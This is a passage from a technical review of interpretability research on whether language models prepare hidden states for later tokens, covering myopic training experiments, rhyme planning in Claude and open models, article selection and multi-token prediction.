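| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Linear probes found sin(10x) in the ordinary models' first-layer states. The probes couldn't have computed it themselves, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship. In the first row, the model never uses about 90% of the sines it computes (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). It computes them anyway because the input so far doesn't show which ones it will need.

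Wu and colleagues found a similar result on a more natural task, training small GPT-2 models to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. They also trained models on numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten digits. With the longer padding, the ordinary model's accuracy on two five-digit numbers rose to 99%, while the myopic model's fell from 39% to 5%. The extra zeros give a model more positions to compute in, but myopic training doesn't reward useful computation there, and the longer input probably makes the relevant digits harder to find.

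### Myopic GPT-2 on ordinary text

These tasks show that transformers learn to prepare when they have to. To test whether ordinary text requires preparation, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the next token, but reading an ordinary model's earlier states | 3.26 |
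| Unable to read earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12. Reading earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and 1.93 in the myopic one. The myopic model therefore gets 94% of the ordinary model's benefit, although losses at later positions did not shape its hidden states. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence for breadcrumbs in models of this size.

But a model that can't see any earlier token is a very weak baseline, so almost any gap looks small next to 2.05. Raising the loss by 0.12 raises perplexity by about 13%. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* reports that nearly tripling a standard model's size, from 131 to 379 million parameters, lowered its loss by 0.21, though on different text. The 0.12 gap is more than half that improvement. Preparation may therefore be well worth learning even if it accounts for a small share of what GPT-2 gains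 from context.

The third row of the table measures how much preparing for later tokens worsens next-token prediction. This model reads earlier states from a frozen ordinary model, so it benefits from any preparation in them but doesn't have to do any itself. Not having to prepare improved its loss by only 0.02. The true effect could be somewhat larger, since training may not have found the best weights for this arrangement. But *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* reports about the same improvement from separating prediction from storage.

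If GPT-2 had to give up much of its next-token accuracy to prepare for later tokens, both figures should have been larger. But a small drop in accuracy doesn't count against pre-caching, because a model with spare capacity could prepare a great deal without making its next prediction much worse. That capacity does seem to have a limit, since *LightMTP* (2026) found that training models to anticipate more of the later tokens eventually made their next-token predictions worse.

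On passages from books, the myopic model had lower loss than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where there is little earlier text to use, but it soon fell behind as the preceding text grew longer. This fits the idea that preparing for later tokens makes a model worse at predicting the next token but helps its later predictions.

### Does preparation matter more in larger models?

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The loss gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with model size from 70 million parameters upward, and scores on several benchmarks followed a similar pattern. They conclude that pre-caching becomes more important with scale and is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

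The Pythia experiment is less direct than the one on GPT-2. Training each model from scratch would have taken too much data, so the researchers started from the public models, which had been trained the ordinary way, and trained them further on 10 million sequences. The myopic models therefore started with any preparation for later tokens that the original training had produced. If some of it survived the further training, the measured gap between the myopic and ordinary models is too small.

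The largest model also made eight times as many updates as the smallest models from the same data, because it processed 64 sequences per update and they processed 512. Its updates were smaller, but it may still have had more opportunity to lose its preparation for later tokens. This could explain part of the growth in the gap, but not the growth between 70 and 160 million parameters, where the settings were the same.

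In *distillation of do language models plan for future tokens* (2024), a summary of the work, a reviewer asks whether training the myopic models for the same number of steps is fair to them. One of the researchers replies that any unfairness would only hurt the myopic model, which strengthens the case that GPT-2 does little pre-caching. That is right for GPT-2, where the gap was small, but the same unfairness would make a large gap weaker evidence of pre-caching, because a myopic model that learns more slowly would do worse even on text where preparing for later tokens doesn't help.

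Wu and colleagues also tracked both parts of the gradient throughout the training of Pythia 410M. The part from each position's own loss was always larger than the part from losses at later positions. This suggests that the next token dominates training, but a smaller signal can still produce features that matter, as it did in Othello.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found that the ability to plan a later word grew with size in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. This is consistent with the trend, but planning of this kind can grow with scale even if pre-caching doesn't. In one example, a feature for "accountant" leads the model to write "an" instead of "a". The planned word determines the next token, so a model could learn the feature entirely from the loss on that token.

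### A much larger gap on children's stories

Rofin and colleagues trained models myopically on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. The myopic models reached a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary models. This gap of 0.76 is over six times the gap in GPT-2 and corresponds to more than twice the perplexity. Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching, although they measured prediction loss rather than the coherence of generated stories.

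To find the features responsible, they also trained probes for ten parts of speech, ten grammatical roles and one feature for how far into the original story a token came. The probes did about as well on myopic models as on ordinary ones. When the researchers traced the features through training, they found that at every layer a state's own next-token loss had contributed more to the grammatical features than later losses had. We would expect this from breadcrumbs, because knowing that "dog" is a noun and the subject helps to predict the next word, and the same information can then help to choose a verb or pronoun later.

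By contrast, later losses contributed more than the state's own loss to the representation of position in the story in the two middle layers of the four-layer model. Their influence began partway through training. But this feature seems unlikely to explain a gap of 0.76, particularly since the myopic models represented it about as well. Most of what the myopic models lacked was probably something the researchers didn't probe for. One candidate is the kind of marking that induction heads need, which would help a model repeat the names of characters and objects.

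### Why the two gaps differ

The experiments on GPT-2 and TinyStories differ in several ways that could affect the gap.

| | GPT-2 | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Numbers in each hidden state | 768 | 128 |
| Training updates | About 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Passes over the training text | 1 | About 4 |
| Do later losses train the keys and values of earlier positions? | Yes | No |
| Myopia gap | 0.12 | 0.76 |

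The most important difference may be in how keys and values are learned. Suppose a story introduces Lily, and the model needs the name again 30 tokens later. The myopic GPT-2 can learn to compute keys that make names easy to find if the hidden state at "Lily" encodes that the token is a name.

The TinyStories models can't learn this directly, because their key and value matrices get a training signal only from each position's attention to itself. The loss at a later position can adjust the query there and how the model uses the value it receives, but not the key or value at "Lily". Part of the 0.76 may therefore come from poorer use of earlier states rather than a lack of preparation in them.

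Depth could matter too. A later position has more room in a twelve-layer model than in a four-layer one to do work that earlier positions didn't. The Pythia results don't fit this explanation well, since the gap grew with model size and the larger models mostly have more layers. The TinyStories models were also trained for only 1,000 updates, so the myopic ones might have narrowed the gap with more training. And tracking and repeating names may help prediction more in these stories, which are short and use a small vocabulary, than in general text.

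Neither paper separates these causes. A fair comparison would require training the same model on the same text with both versions of the cut. A TinyStories model that can't read earlier positions at all would also help, by showing how much of the available context the myopic models were using. Until then, the 0.76 is good evidence that small models benefit from later training signals, but not a reliable estimate of how much they pre-cache.

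### Measuring immediate and later effects in Gemma

Rofin and colleagues couldn't retrain a large model to trace where its features came from, so they examined what features do in a finished one, Gemma 2 2B. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Theirs had about 16,000 directions for the states after layer 15. For each feature, they collected texts that activate it strongly, removed it at the position where it was strongest, and measured how much the predictions changed there and over the following ten tokens:

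Q(w) = sum of the KL divergences at later positions / KL divergence at the feature's own position

Suppose removing a feature changes the next-token prediction by 0.2 and each of the ten later predictions by 0.01. Then Q is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. A feature with the same effect at every position would have a Q of about 10, so a Q of 1 still means that the feature affects the next token about ten times as much as the average later token.

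The researchers show that Q approximates the ratio of the pre-cached training signal to the direct one for that feature. Both signals reach the weights through the same hidden state, so the calculation below that state cancels out, leaving the ratio of how much a change in the feature would raise the later losses to how much it would raise the next-token loss. If the model's probabilities are correct, the average rise in each loss equals the KL divergence. The argument assumes that the model fits its data perfectly and that the changes are small, and neither is quite true when researchers remove a whole feature from a real model. Q also leaves out circuit sharing, which was the largest influence on useless squares in Othello.

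### Extreme values and computer code

For the 14,565 features with a substantial effect, Q ranged from 0.002 to over 13,000. The highest-scoring feature responds to class and method definitions in programs. Features for function calls, control flow and software licences also scored high. Features for references to scripts in web pages and for the article "An" had some of the lowest values. "An" strongly limits the next word but does little to narrow down the words after that.

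Rofin and colleagues had language models label each feature as related or unrelated to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure. Q varied more among the related features. The standard deviation of its natural logarithm was 1.63 for these and 1.23 for the rest, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplies Q by about 5.1 in the first group and 3.4 in the second. When the researchers added high-Q features to the residual stream, the model wrote more code and punctuation. They saw no such effect for low-Q features.

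Their explanation is that code requires keeping track of information that helps predict later tokens. After "class Dog" in a program, the model can predict a colon without keeping track of the class. But the fact that a class has begun affects what can come on the next line, so it makes sense to store it.

The same example shows a weakness of the measure. If the next token is nearly certain, removing almost any feature will barely change that prediction, and dividing by such a small change gives an enormous Q. A feature with a total later effect of 1 and an immediate effect of 0.0001 has a Q of 10,000. Since the researchers average Q over several texts, one such case can dominate the result. Nine texts with a Q of 1 and one with a Q of 10,000 average about 1,001. Code alternates between forced tokens and free choices more than most prose does, which could produce very high and very low Q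 values even if the model prepared no more for code than for anything else.

### Are the features with later effects the ones that allow look-ahead?

If pre-caching explains why researchers can read later tokens from a hidden state, features with a high Q should be especially useful for reading those tokens. To test this, Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps from Gemma's layer-15 states to tokens up to five places further ahead, using the model's own unembedding to decode each map's output. They then found the directions each map relies on most and measured how closely each feature aligned with them.

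The correlation with Q was negative for every map. Features that mainly affect later predictions aligned less with the directions used for look-ahead than features that mainly affect the next prediction. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and conclude that look-ahead comes from different positions needing similar features, not from implicit planning.

This is a reasonable explanation for the Future Lens results, and it fits the finding that later tokens were easiest to read when GPT-J was confident about the next one. It also means that being able to read a later token isn't by itself evidence that the model prepared for it. The model may not even use the information. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read a coming rhyme from the end of the previous line in many models, but found only one that relied on the information at that position.

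The correlation is much weaker evidence about pre-caching in general. A linear map picks up features that predict a particular token at a fixed distance, and prepared information often doesn't do that. Induction heads, for example, rely on earlier states that record the previous token. This record doesn't indicate which token will come five places later, and it becomes useful only when a later position attends back to it. The map can't perform that step, so it would give the feature little weight even if the model depended on it heavily.

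Five tokens is also a short range. Nearby tokens often belong to the same phrase as the next token, so breadcrumbs should work best at this range. Preparation should matter more for a bracket that closes 50 tokens later or a character who returns in the next paragraph. Q is similarly limited because it includes effects over only ten tokens.

The link with code could produce a negative correlation on its own. The maps were trained on a broad mixture of text, so their most important directions should be the ones that help with common words. A feature that is active only in class definitions would line up poorly with these directions whether the model learned it for the next token or for later ones. The researchers also measured only how features line up with the maps, and didn't remove high-Q features to see whether look-ahead got worse.

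Finally, Q describes a feature's effects in the finished model, which may not be why the feature developed. Rofin and colleagues followed the gradient throughout training in Othello and TinyStories, but in Gemma they could study only the end of training. A model might first learn to track the subject of a sentence because this helps it predict a verb several tokens later, and then start using the same feature to predict the next word as well. The feature's Q would fall, and it would look like a breadcrumb even though it had developed to help predict the verb.

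## Planning a rhyme before the line is written

Features that help a model predict the next token often help it predict the few tokens after that too. To test whether models prepare for later tokens, researchers need a case where the features useful for a later token differ from those useful for the next one. Rhyming couplets are a good candidate. If the first line ends in "grab it", few words can end the second line, but almost any word can begin it. The second line also has to lead up to its rhyme, so a model that chooses the last word only when it gets there may have started a sentence that no rhyming word fits.

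### What would count as a plan

Convincing evidence of planning shows that a hidden state encodes the rhyme word well before the model writes it, that changing this state changes the ending, and that the words in between change to suit the new ending.

Predicting a later word from a model's internal state doesn't show that the model planned the word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning. The paper calls it forward planning when an internal representation causes the model to write a later word, and backward planning when the representation also causes the model to write the words that lead up to that word. After "The capital of Texas", for example, a state might encode "Austin" and cause the model to write it two tokens later. This would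 be backward planning only if the representation of "Austin" also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes a more formal test. A feature passes if the unembedding links its direction to a particular later word and subtracting that direction from an earlier hidden state changes that word. The paper treats effects on the words in between as a consequence of planning.

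### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan. They expected one set of features to favour words that made sense and another to favour words that rhymed, with the two combining only at the last word.

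To trace the computation, the researchers built a replacement model, which approximates Claude's feed-forward layers with 30 million features that are mostly inactive on any given text. Working backwards from "rabbit", they found that features important to producing the word were active at the line break, before the second line began. At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these supported "rabbit" at the end of the line.

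They then intervened on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". In another test, they suppressed the features for both candidate words and added one for "green", at one position at a time. The ending changed only when they did this at the line break.

The words in between changed too. The "rabbit" features had strengthened features for comparisons, which helped produce "like" in the middle of the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to use a transition that suited "habit" instead.

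Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." That line leads naturally to its last word but doesn't rhyme. The 70% therefore measures how well the model can write towards an injected word, not how often it chooses its own rhyme in advance. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the replacement model lacked the right features for the other half, or Claude doesn't always plan.

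The replacement model also copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them, and it doesn't reproduce the hidden states exactly. The researchers say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The interventions are stronger evidence because they change the real model's output, but other groups can't repeat them without access to Claude's weights.

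### Changing the ending in later Claude models

Anthropic's researchers have since found similar behaviour with two other methods. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. At the line break after "grab it", the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's state repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. In one of these descriptions, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed a state from both the original and the edited description, and added the difference to the model's state at the line break.

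The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or may matter more at a layer they didn't change.

The other method is the Jacobian lens, which finds directions that make the model more likely to output a word now or later. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the first line is "The soldier marched into the night," and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the hidden states, the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "the morning light".

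Both endings rhyme with "night", so the model must have represented a particular word as well as a sound. But the researchers made the swap at every position, so the experiment can't show that the state at the line break was responsible. Also, the change they report is in the word just before the rhyme, and a model could choose that word well without planning the whole line.

### Steering 23 open models

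Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used a simpler intervention that needs no replacement model. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ain", they collected 105 first lines and set 20 aside for testing. They then computed a steering vector for moving from one family to another:

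steering vector = 1.5 × (average state for the new rhyme − average state for the old rhyme)

They added this vector at one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and used whichever layer and position worked best.

The measure of forward planning was how often the second line ended in the new rhyme family. With steering, nearly every model ended the line in that family about as often as it normally rhymed. The exceptions were two base models that rhymed poorly even without steering.

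The test for backward planning shows the model only the second line, with its last word removed, and asks it to fill in the gap. One such line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Without the first line, the model has no cue to rhyme with "brick". If it still supplies "-ick" words more often than it does for lines written to other rhymes, the words before the gap must favour them. All 23 models scored above chance.

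That alone could reflect the topic, since a first line ending in "rain" may lead to a second line about the weather whether or not the model plans a rhyme. The steered lines are better evidence because they follow the same first lines as the unsteered ones. They favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as the unsteered lines favoured the original one.

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal among these models. Their results show that the intended rhyme affects earlier words, but not that every model had chosen a rhyme before starting the line. In most models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line. Making the state at "pain" resemble the state at "sick" is much like replacing the word. Later positions can attend back to that state and compute a rhyme with "sick" when one is needed.

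A closer study of Gemma 2 9B suggests that much of the adjustment comes late in the second line. Two attention heads carried most of the rhyme information from the end of the first line. Copying only their steered outputs into an unsteered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affected the next word only near its end.

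*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports something similar in Qwen3. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line end cause the model to attend to the first line and retrieve its rhyme sound. Steering toward a different sound at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, which normally rhyme about 60% of the time. To test for backward planning, in which the model chooses earlier words to set up the rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the steered second lines and had the model complete them while still steering. The model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme from either, so the words that steering had changed earlier in the line didn't make the new rhyme more likely.

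This seems to contradict the results of Maar and colleagues, whose models included Qwen3. But the Qwen3 test kept steering the model towards the rhyme while it filled the gap, which could hide a small contribution from the preceding words. Removing the first line, as Maar and colleagues did, makes a small contribution easier to detect. Both results fit a model that adjusts a few words near the rhyme but doesn't build the whole line around it.

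### Decodable plans and causally active plans

A model could encode the coming rhyme at the line break without using it there, so Ma and Rui tested encoding and use separately in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. To test encoding, they trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word from the hidden state at the line break, and compared them with probes at the first word of the second line. If the model only accumulated information as it wrote, the probes at the later position should do at least as well. In the larger models, the probes at the line break did clearly better.

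They then replaced hidden states. One prompt was "She felt a sudden sense of fright, and hoped that", with a line break after "fright,". They ran it again with "fear" in place of "fright" and copied the hidden state at a chosen position from that run into the original one. If the model then ended the line with a word such as "appear", the copied state had changed the rhyme.

| Model | Is the rhyme easier to read at the line break than one word later? | Redirected by replacing the last word's states | Redirected by replacing the line break's states |
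|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | No clear difference | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | No clear difference | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Yes | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 85% | 67% |

These percentages come from replacing the states at all layers at once. Only Gemma 3 27B passed both tests. The other models in the table that encode the rhyme at the line break don't seem to use that encoding, and instead attend back to the last word of the first line. The probes may simply detect information that the line break picked up by attending to that word.

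In Gemma 3 27B, the influence on the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Before then, replacing the last word's state works well. Replacing the line break's state works best at layer 33, where it redirects 63% of the rhymes. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Replacing only the information that those heads carried from the last word to the line break redirected 57% of the rhymes. These estimates are rough because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts. The 95% interval for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%.

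Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked in Gemma 3 27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. It worked in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, so a model can learn to use the line break this way without instruction tuning. Size can't fully explain which models do this either, since a 9-billion-parameter Gemma does and a 70-billion-parameter Llama doesn't.

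### When a change at the line break affects only the next word

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) looked for the same mechanism in models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B had to write the last line of a four-line poem, and Jacopin added features for "around" at the line break just before it. The model started the line with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, but there was no good evidence that the added features changed the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out," which still rhymes with "about", the last word of the previous line.

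Jacopin may have tested the wrong features, having chosen them for the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced theirs back from a completed rhyme. So Jacopin also replaced the entire state at the line break, at every layer, with the state from a nearly identical poem whose previous line ended in a different rhyme. The new line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two states did differ, so the line break encoded something about the preceding word, but replacing the state had almost no effect on the rhyme.

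Jacopin describes the planning mechanism as "not recovered" in these models rather than refuted, which is fair because they are much smaller than Claude. The initial success measure was misleading because it counted a line as a redirected rhyme if it started with "around" and repeated the word at the end. With such lines included, steering seemed to increase redirected rhymes from 21 to 38 out of 720. Among lines that didn't contain "around" at all, redirected rhymes fell from 17 to none.

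### Choosing "a" or "an"

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires planning over a much shorter distance, because the choice depends on the sound of the next word. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies this choice in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Kim and Lee first found a direction in the token embeddings that separates words starting with a vowel sound from the rest. They fitted it only on words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana", but it also correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, including "hour" and "university".

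Kim and Lee then fitted linear maps, as in Future Lens, from the state that predicts the article to the state that predicts the following word. In late layers, the top five tokens decoded from the map's output included the actual word about 90% of the time. The same method did much worse on randomly chosen tokens. The 90% figure would probably be lower in ordinary text, because they kept only examples where the model correctly predicted both the article and the next word.

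To test whether the forecast word affects the choice between "a" and "an", the researchers mapped the vowel direction back into the earlier state and changed the state's component along it. At the best layers, this switched the model's article in 84% to 90% of cases. They take this as evidence that the article depends on the forecast word's sound. But "an" always comes before a vowel sound, so the linear map could have learned to connect the two directly. Changing the state along the mapped direction might then just raise the score of "an", whatever the forecast word is.

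*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* addresses this problem in its "accountant" example, where the prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is". The researchers strengthened the "accountant" features while holding the model's other features fixed. This affected the choice between "a" and "an" much less than when the other features could respond, so the "accountant" features act mostly through other features rather than by directly raising the probability of "an".

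Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit and so have nothing to plan. The researchers reply that models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where a single stored unit is much less plausible. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it should have, while the two smallest always chose "a". Maar and colleagues, however, could change the article in all 23 of their models by steering the model, at the end of a question, towards a different answer. A model may therefore have some of the planning mechanism before it can reliably overcome its bias towards the more common "a".

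### Does this kind of planning divide the two views?

The loss on the article alone ("a" or "an") could train a model to forecast the noun. Suppose an article and a noun must come next, and the possible nouns are "accountant" with probability 0.7, "auditor" with 0.1 and "bookkeeper" with 0.2. The right probability for "an" is then 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. To compute this, a model needs some estimate of which noun is coming, even if it never represents each noun separately.

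So the a/an experiments can't distinguish between the two views. If every layer refines a next-token guess, the state could still represent "accountant", because refining the guess at the article requires the noun. The state would also represent "accountant" if the middle layers held concepts for later use.

The same argument applies to "the coming fight". After "the", the model has to predict an adjective, and the choice depends on whether the line will end in "fight" or "light". Human poets usually lead up to their rhymes, so a model trained on their poems can predict the middle of a line better if it has guessed the end. This makes it harder to use rhymes to study preparation, because effects on the words in between are the best evidence that a model is planning, but they also mean that the next-token loss at each of those words can train the plan.

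The line break is a better place to test the two views, because "rabbit" does little to predict "His". The clearest evidence comes from Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui's prompts already included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and these were the same in both runs, so replacing the state at the line break couldn't have changed the rhyme by changing the next word. Later positions must have used rhyme information from the line break, either directly or through other states. This is hard to explain if a state only refines its own next-token prediction.

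Most of the open models instead leave the rhyme information at the last word of the first line and retrieve it from there. Even in Gemma, the result shows what the state is used for, but not which losses trained it. The weights that find a rhyme near the end of a line also run at the line break, so the information could have first appeared at the line break through circuit sharing. None of the rhyme experiments followed the training signal the way Rofin and colleagues did for Othello.

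## How hidden states change when the training objective changes

If next-token prediction shapes hidden states, a model trained on a different task should have different ones. Comparing the two models isolates the effect of the task only if nothing else differs. In practice, something else nearly always differs, most often the causal mask, the training data or the number of layers.

### One architecture, three tasks

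Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained six-layer transformers of the same design on the same English sentences for three tasks. The first was next-token prediction. The second was masked-word prediction, for which they picked 15% of the tokens, replaced most of them with a mask symbol or a random token, and trained the model to recover the originals. The third was translation, in which a second network used the hidden states to write the translated sentence.

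To estimate how much a layer's states reveal about the current token, they collected 5 million states at the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted them into 10,000 clusters of similar vectors. They then computed the mutual information between a state's cluster c and its token w:

I = sum over all c and w of p(c, w) × log₂( p(c, w) / (p(c) × p(w)) )

This measures how much knowing the cluster narrows down the token. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are the only tokens and are equally common. The result is 1 bit if every cluster contains only one token, 0 bits if every cluster is an even mixture, and 0.19 bits if every cluster is three quarters one token.

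| Task | Information about the current token | Information about the token to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | Falls from layer to layer | Rises |
| Masked word | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers | Rises |
| Translation | Falls much less | Nothing to predict at this position |

The recovery in the second row makes sense because a masked-word model has to output the token that belongs at its own position. Where the researchers had swapped in a random word, the hidden states lost information about that word and gained information about the original. So in both prediction tasks, the hidden states in the upper layers move towards the token the model is trained to predict. Models trained on different tasks also differed much more than two models trained on the same task from different random starts.

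The tasks differed in more than their targets, though. The next-token model could see only earlier words, while the masked-word and translation models saw the whole sentence. The masked-word model trained for a fixed million steps, while the others trained until they stopped improving. The masked-word model also trained on corrupted input. Rare words had an extreme influence on other positions in the next-token model and in the first layer of the translation model, but not in the lower layers of the masked-word model. This influence disappeared when Voita and colleagues retrained the next-token and translation models with 10% of their input tokens replaced at random, so the difference came from noise in the input rather than from what the model had to predict.

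Clusters also reflect only the most prominent differences between states, so a falling curve means that the current token becomes less prominent in the states, which may still encode it.

### Predicting several tokens from one state

A smaller change keeps the causal mask and asks each position to predict more. In multi-token prediction, as Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, a shared stack of layers called the trunk produces one state per position. Separate heads, each a single transformer layer, then predict the next token, the one after it, and so on up to n tokens ahead:

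loss = − sum over positions t, and over i from 1 to n, of log p(token t+i | tokens 1 to t)

The model can generate text using the next-token head alone, but training has optimized the hidden states at the top of the trunk for predicting n tokens.

The researchers offer an argument for what this favours. Let X be the next token and Y the one after it, and let H stand for uncertainty and I for mutual information. Then

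H(X) = H(X | Y) + I(X; Y)

H(X) + H(Y) = H(X | Y) + 2 × I(X; Y) + H(Y | X)

Next-token prediction has to reduce the quantity in the first line, and two-token prediction has to reduce the quantity in the second. The paper sets aside the last term because it comes up again at the following position. In the remaining terms, the information shared by X and Y counts twice. Two-token training therefore puts extra weight on features that help predict both tokens, the same features the breadcrumbs hypothesis relies on.

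In 7-billion-parameter models trained on code, four-token prediction raised the share of problems solved on one benchmark from 30.0% to 33.8%. Small models did worse with four-token prediction, and it did not improve scores on multiple-choice questions about ordinary language. Gloeckle and colleagues kept the number of parameters equal by removing a layer from the trunk for each head they added, so the four-token model also had three fewer layers between the input and its next-token prediction.

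To study one particular feature, the researchers trained small models on children's stories, then tested them on stories whose characters had random two-token names. Once a name has appeared, predicting its second token only requires copying, which induction heads can do. Training models to predict the next two tokens at once made those with up to 30 million parameters (not counting embeddings) much better at this, but the advantage was gone at 100 million. It also disappeared in all but the two smallest models when the researchers added many books to the training data, from which the models learned copying early on. So next-token prediction can produce this copying feature too, given a large enough model or suitable text.

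### What happens to the last layer

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, measured how hidden states changed with the training objective in six-layer transformers that had learned to find routes through networks of 100 nodes. They collected pairs of last-layer states where the next tokens differed but a later token was the same. For example, if one route goes from A to C to E and another from B to D to E, the states at A and B form such a pair. For a randomly connected network, the table shows how much higher the cosine similarity was for these pairs than for random pairs.

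| Tokens predicted in training | Same token 2 steps ahead | 3 steps ahead | 4 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| 4 | 0.176 | 0.162 | 0.171 |

With ordinary next-token training, last-layer states are hardly more similar when they share a later token, as we would expect from the gradient at that layer. Their similarity rises sharply once the loss includes that later token, mostly at the distances the loss covers. The transformer and the training routes stayed the same, but the multi-token versions had extra layers for predicting the later tokens, and the researchers discarded these layers after training.

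Making these states more alike can make next-token predictions less accurate, because A and B still need different next tokens. The researchers illustrated this with a linear model trained on the two routes above. Because C and D both lead to E, two-token training strengthened the step from A to D, which neither route contains. In the transformers, four-token training lowered the total probability of legal next steps from 99.5% to 98.5%. Zhong and colleagues reduced this side effect with an additional loss that ties each forecast to the hidden state the model later reaches.

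In larger models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, a linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection 92.6% of the time after next-token training and 96.4% after eight-token training. Eight-token training also raised the average similarity between the states of two routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination, from 0.69 to 0.82. The models' predictions barely became more consistent across such pairs, and both models produced valid routes over 99% of the time. The objective changed the geometry of the last layer here but had little effect on the models' output.

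### How far ahead the prompt's states look

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (September 2025) addresses a related question about the layers below the last by comparing next-token and multi-token training in models the size of the smallest GPT-3. It uses the same kind of mutual information as Voita and colleagues but groups states differently.

1. A learned encoder compresses all the prompt's hidden states, except those in the last layer, into one of a fixed set of codes. Training keeps the codes informative by requiring a decoder to reconstruct the states from them.
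2. A second encoder does the same for the last-layer state behind each token that the model goes on to generate.
3. The researchers count how often each pair of codes occurs together and compute the mutual information.

On sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt's hidden states shared the most information with the first prediction and about a fifth as much with the prediction ten tokens later. Multi-token training slowed this decline only slightly.

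The second task was to find a path between two nodes of a graph. For paths of four nodes, the prompt's states shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first, as we would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal. For paths of six nodes, the shared information stayed high along the whole path. The two training objectives produced the same patterns.

Each graph had two correct paths and a dead end, and the three shared no nodes. The prompt's hidden states shared more information with the correct path that the model didn't take than with the dead end. All three paths are in the prompt, so this difference makes it less likely that the states merely summarise the input.

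| | Four-node paths, next-token | Four-node paths, multi-token | Six-node paths, next-token | Six-node paths, multi-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 88% | 60% | 85% |
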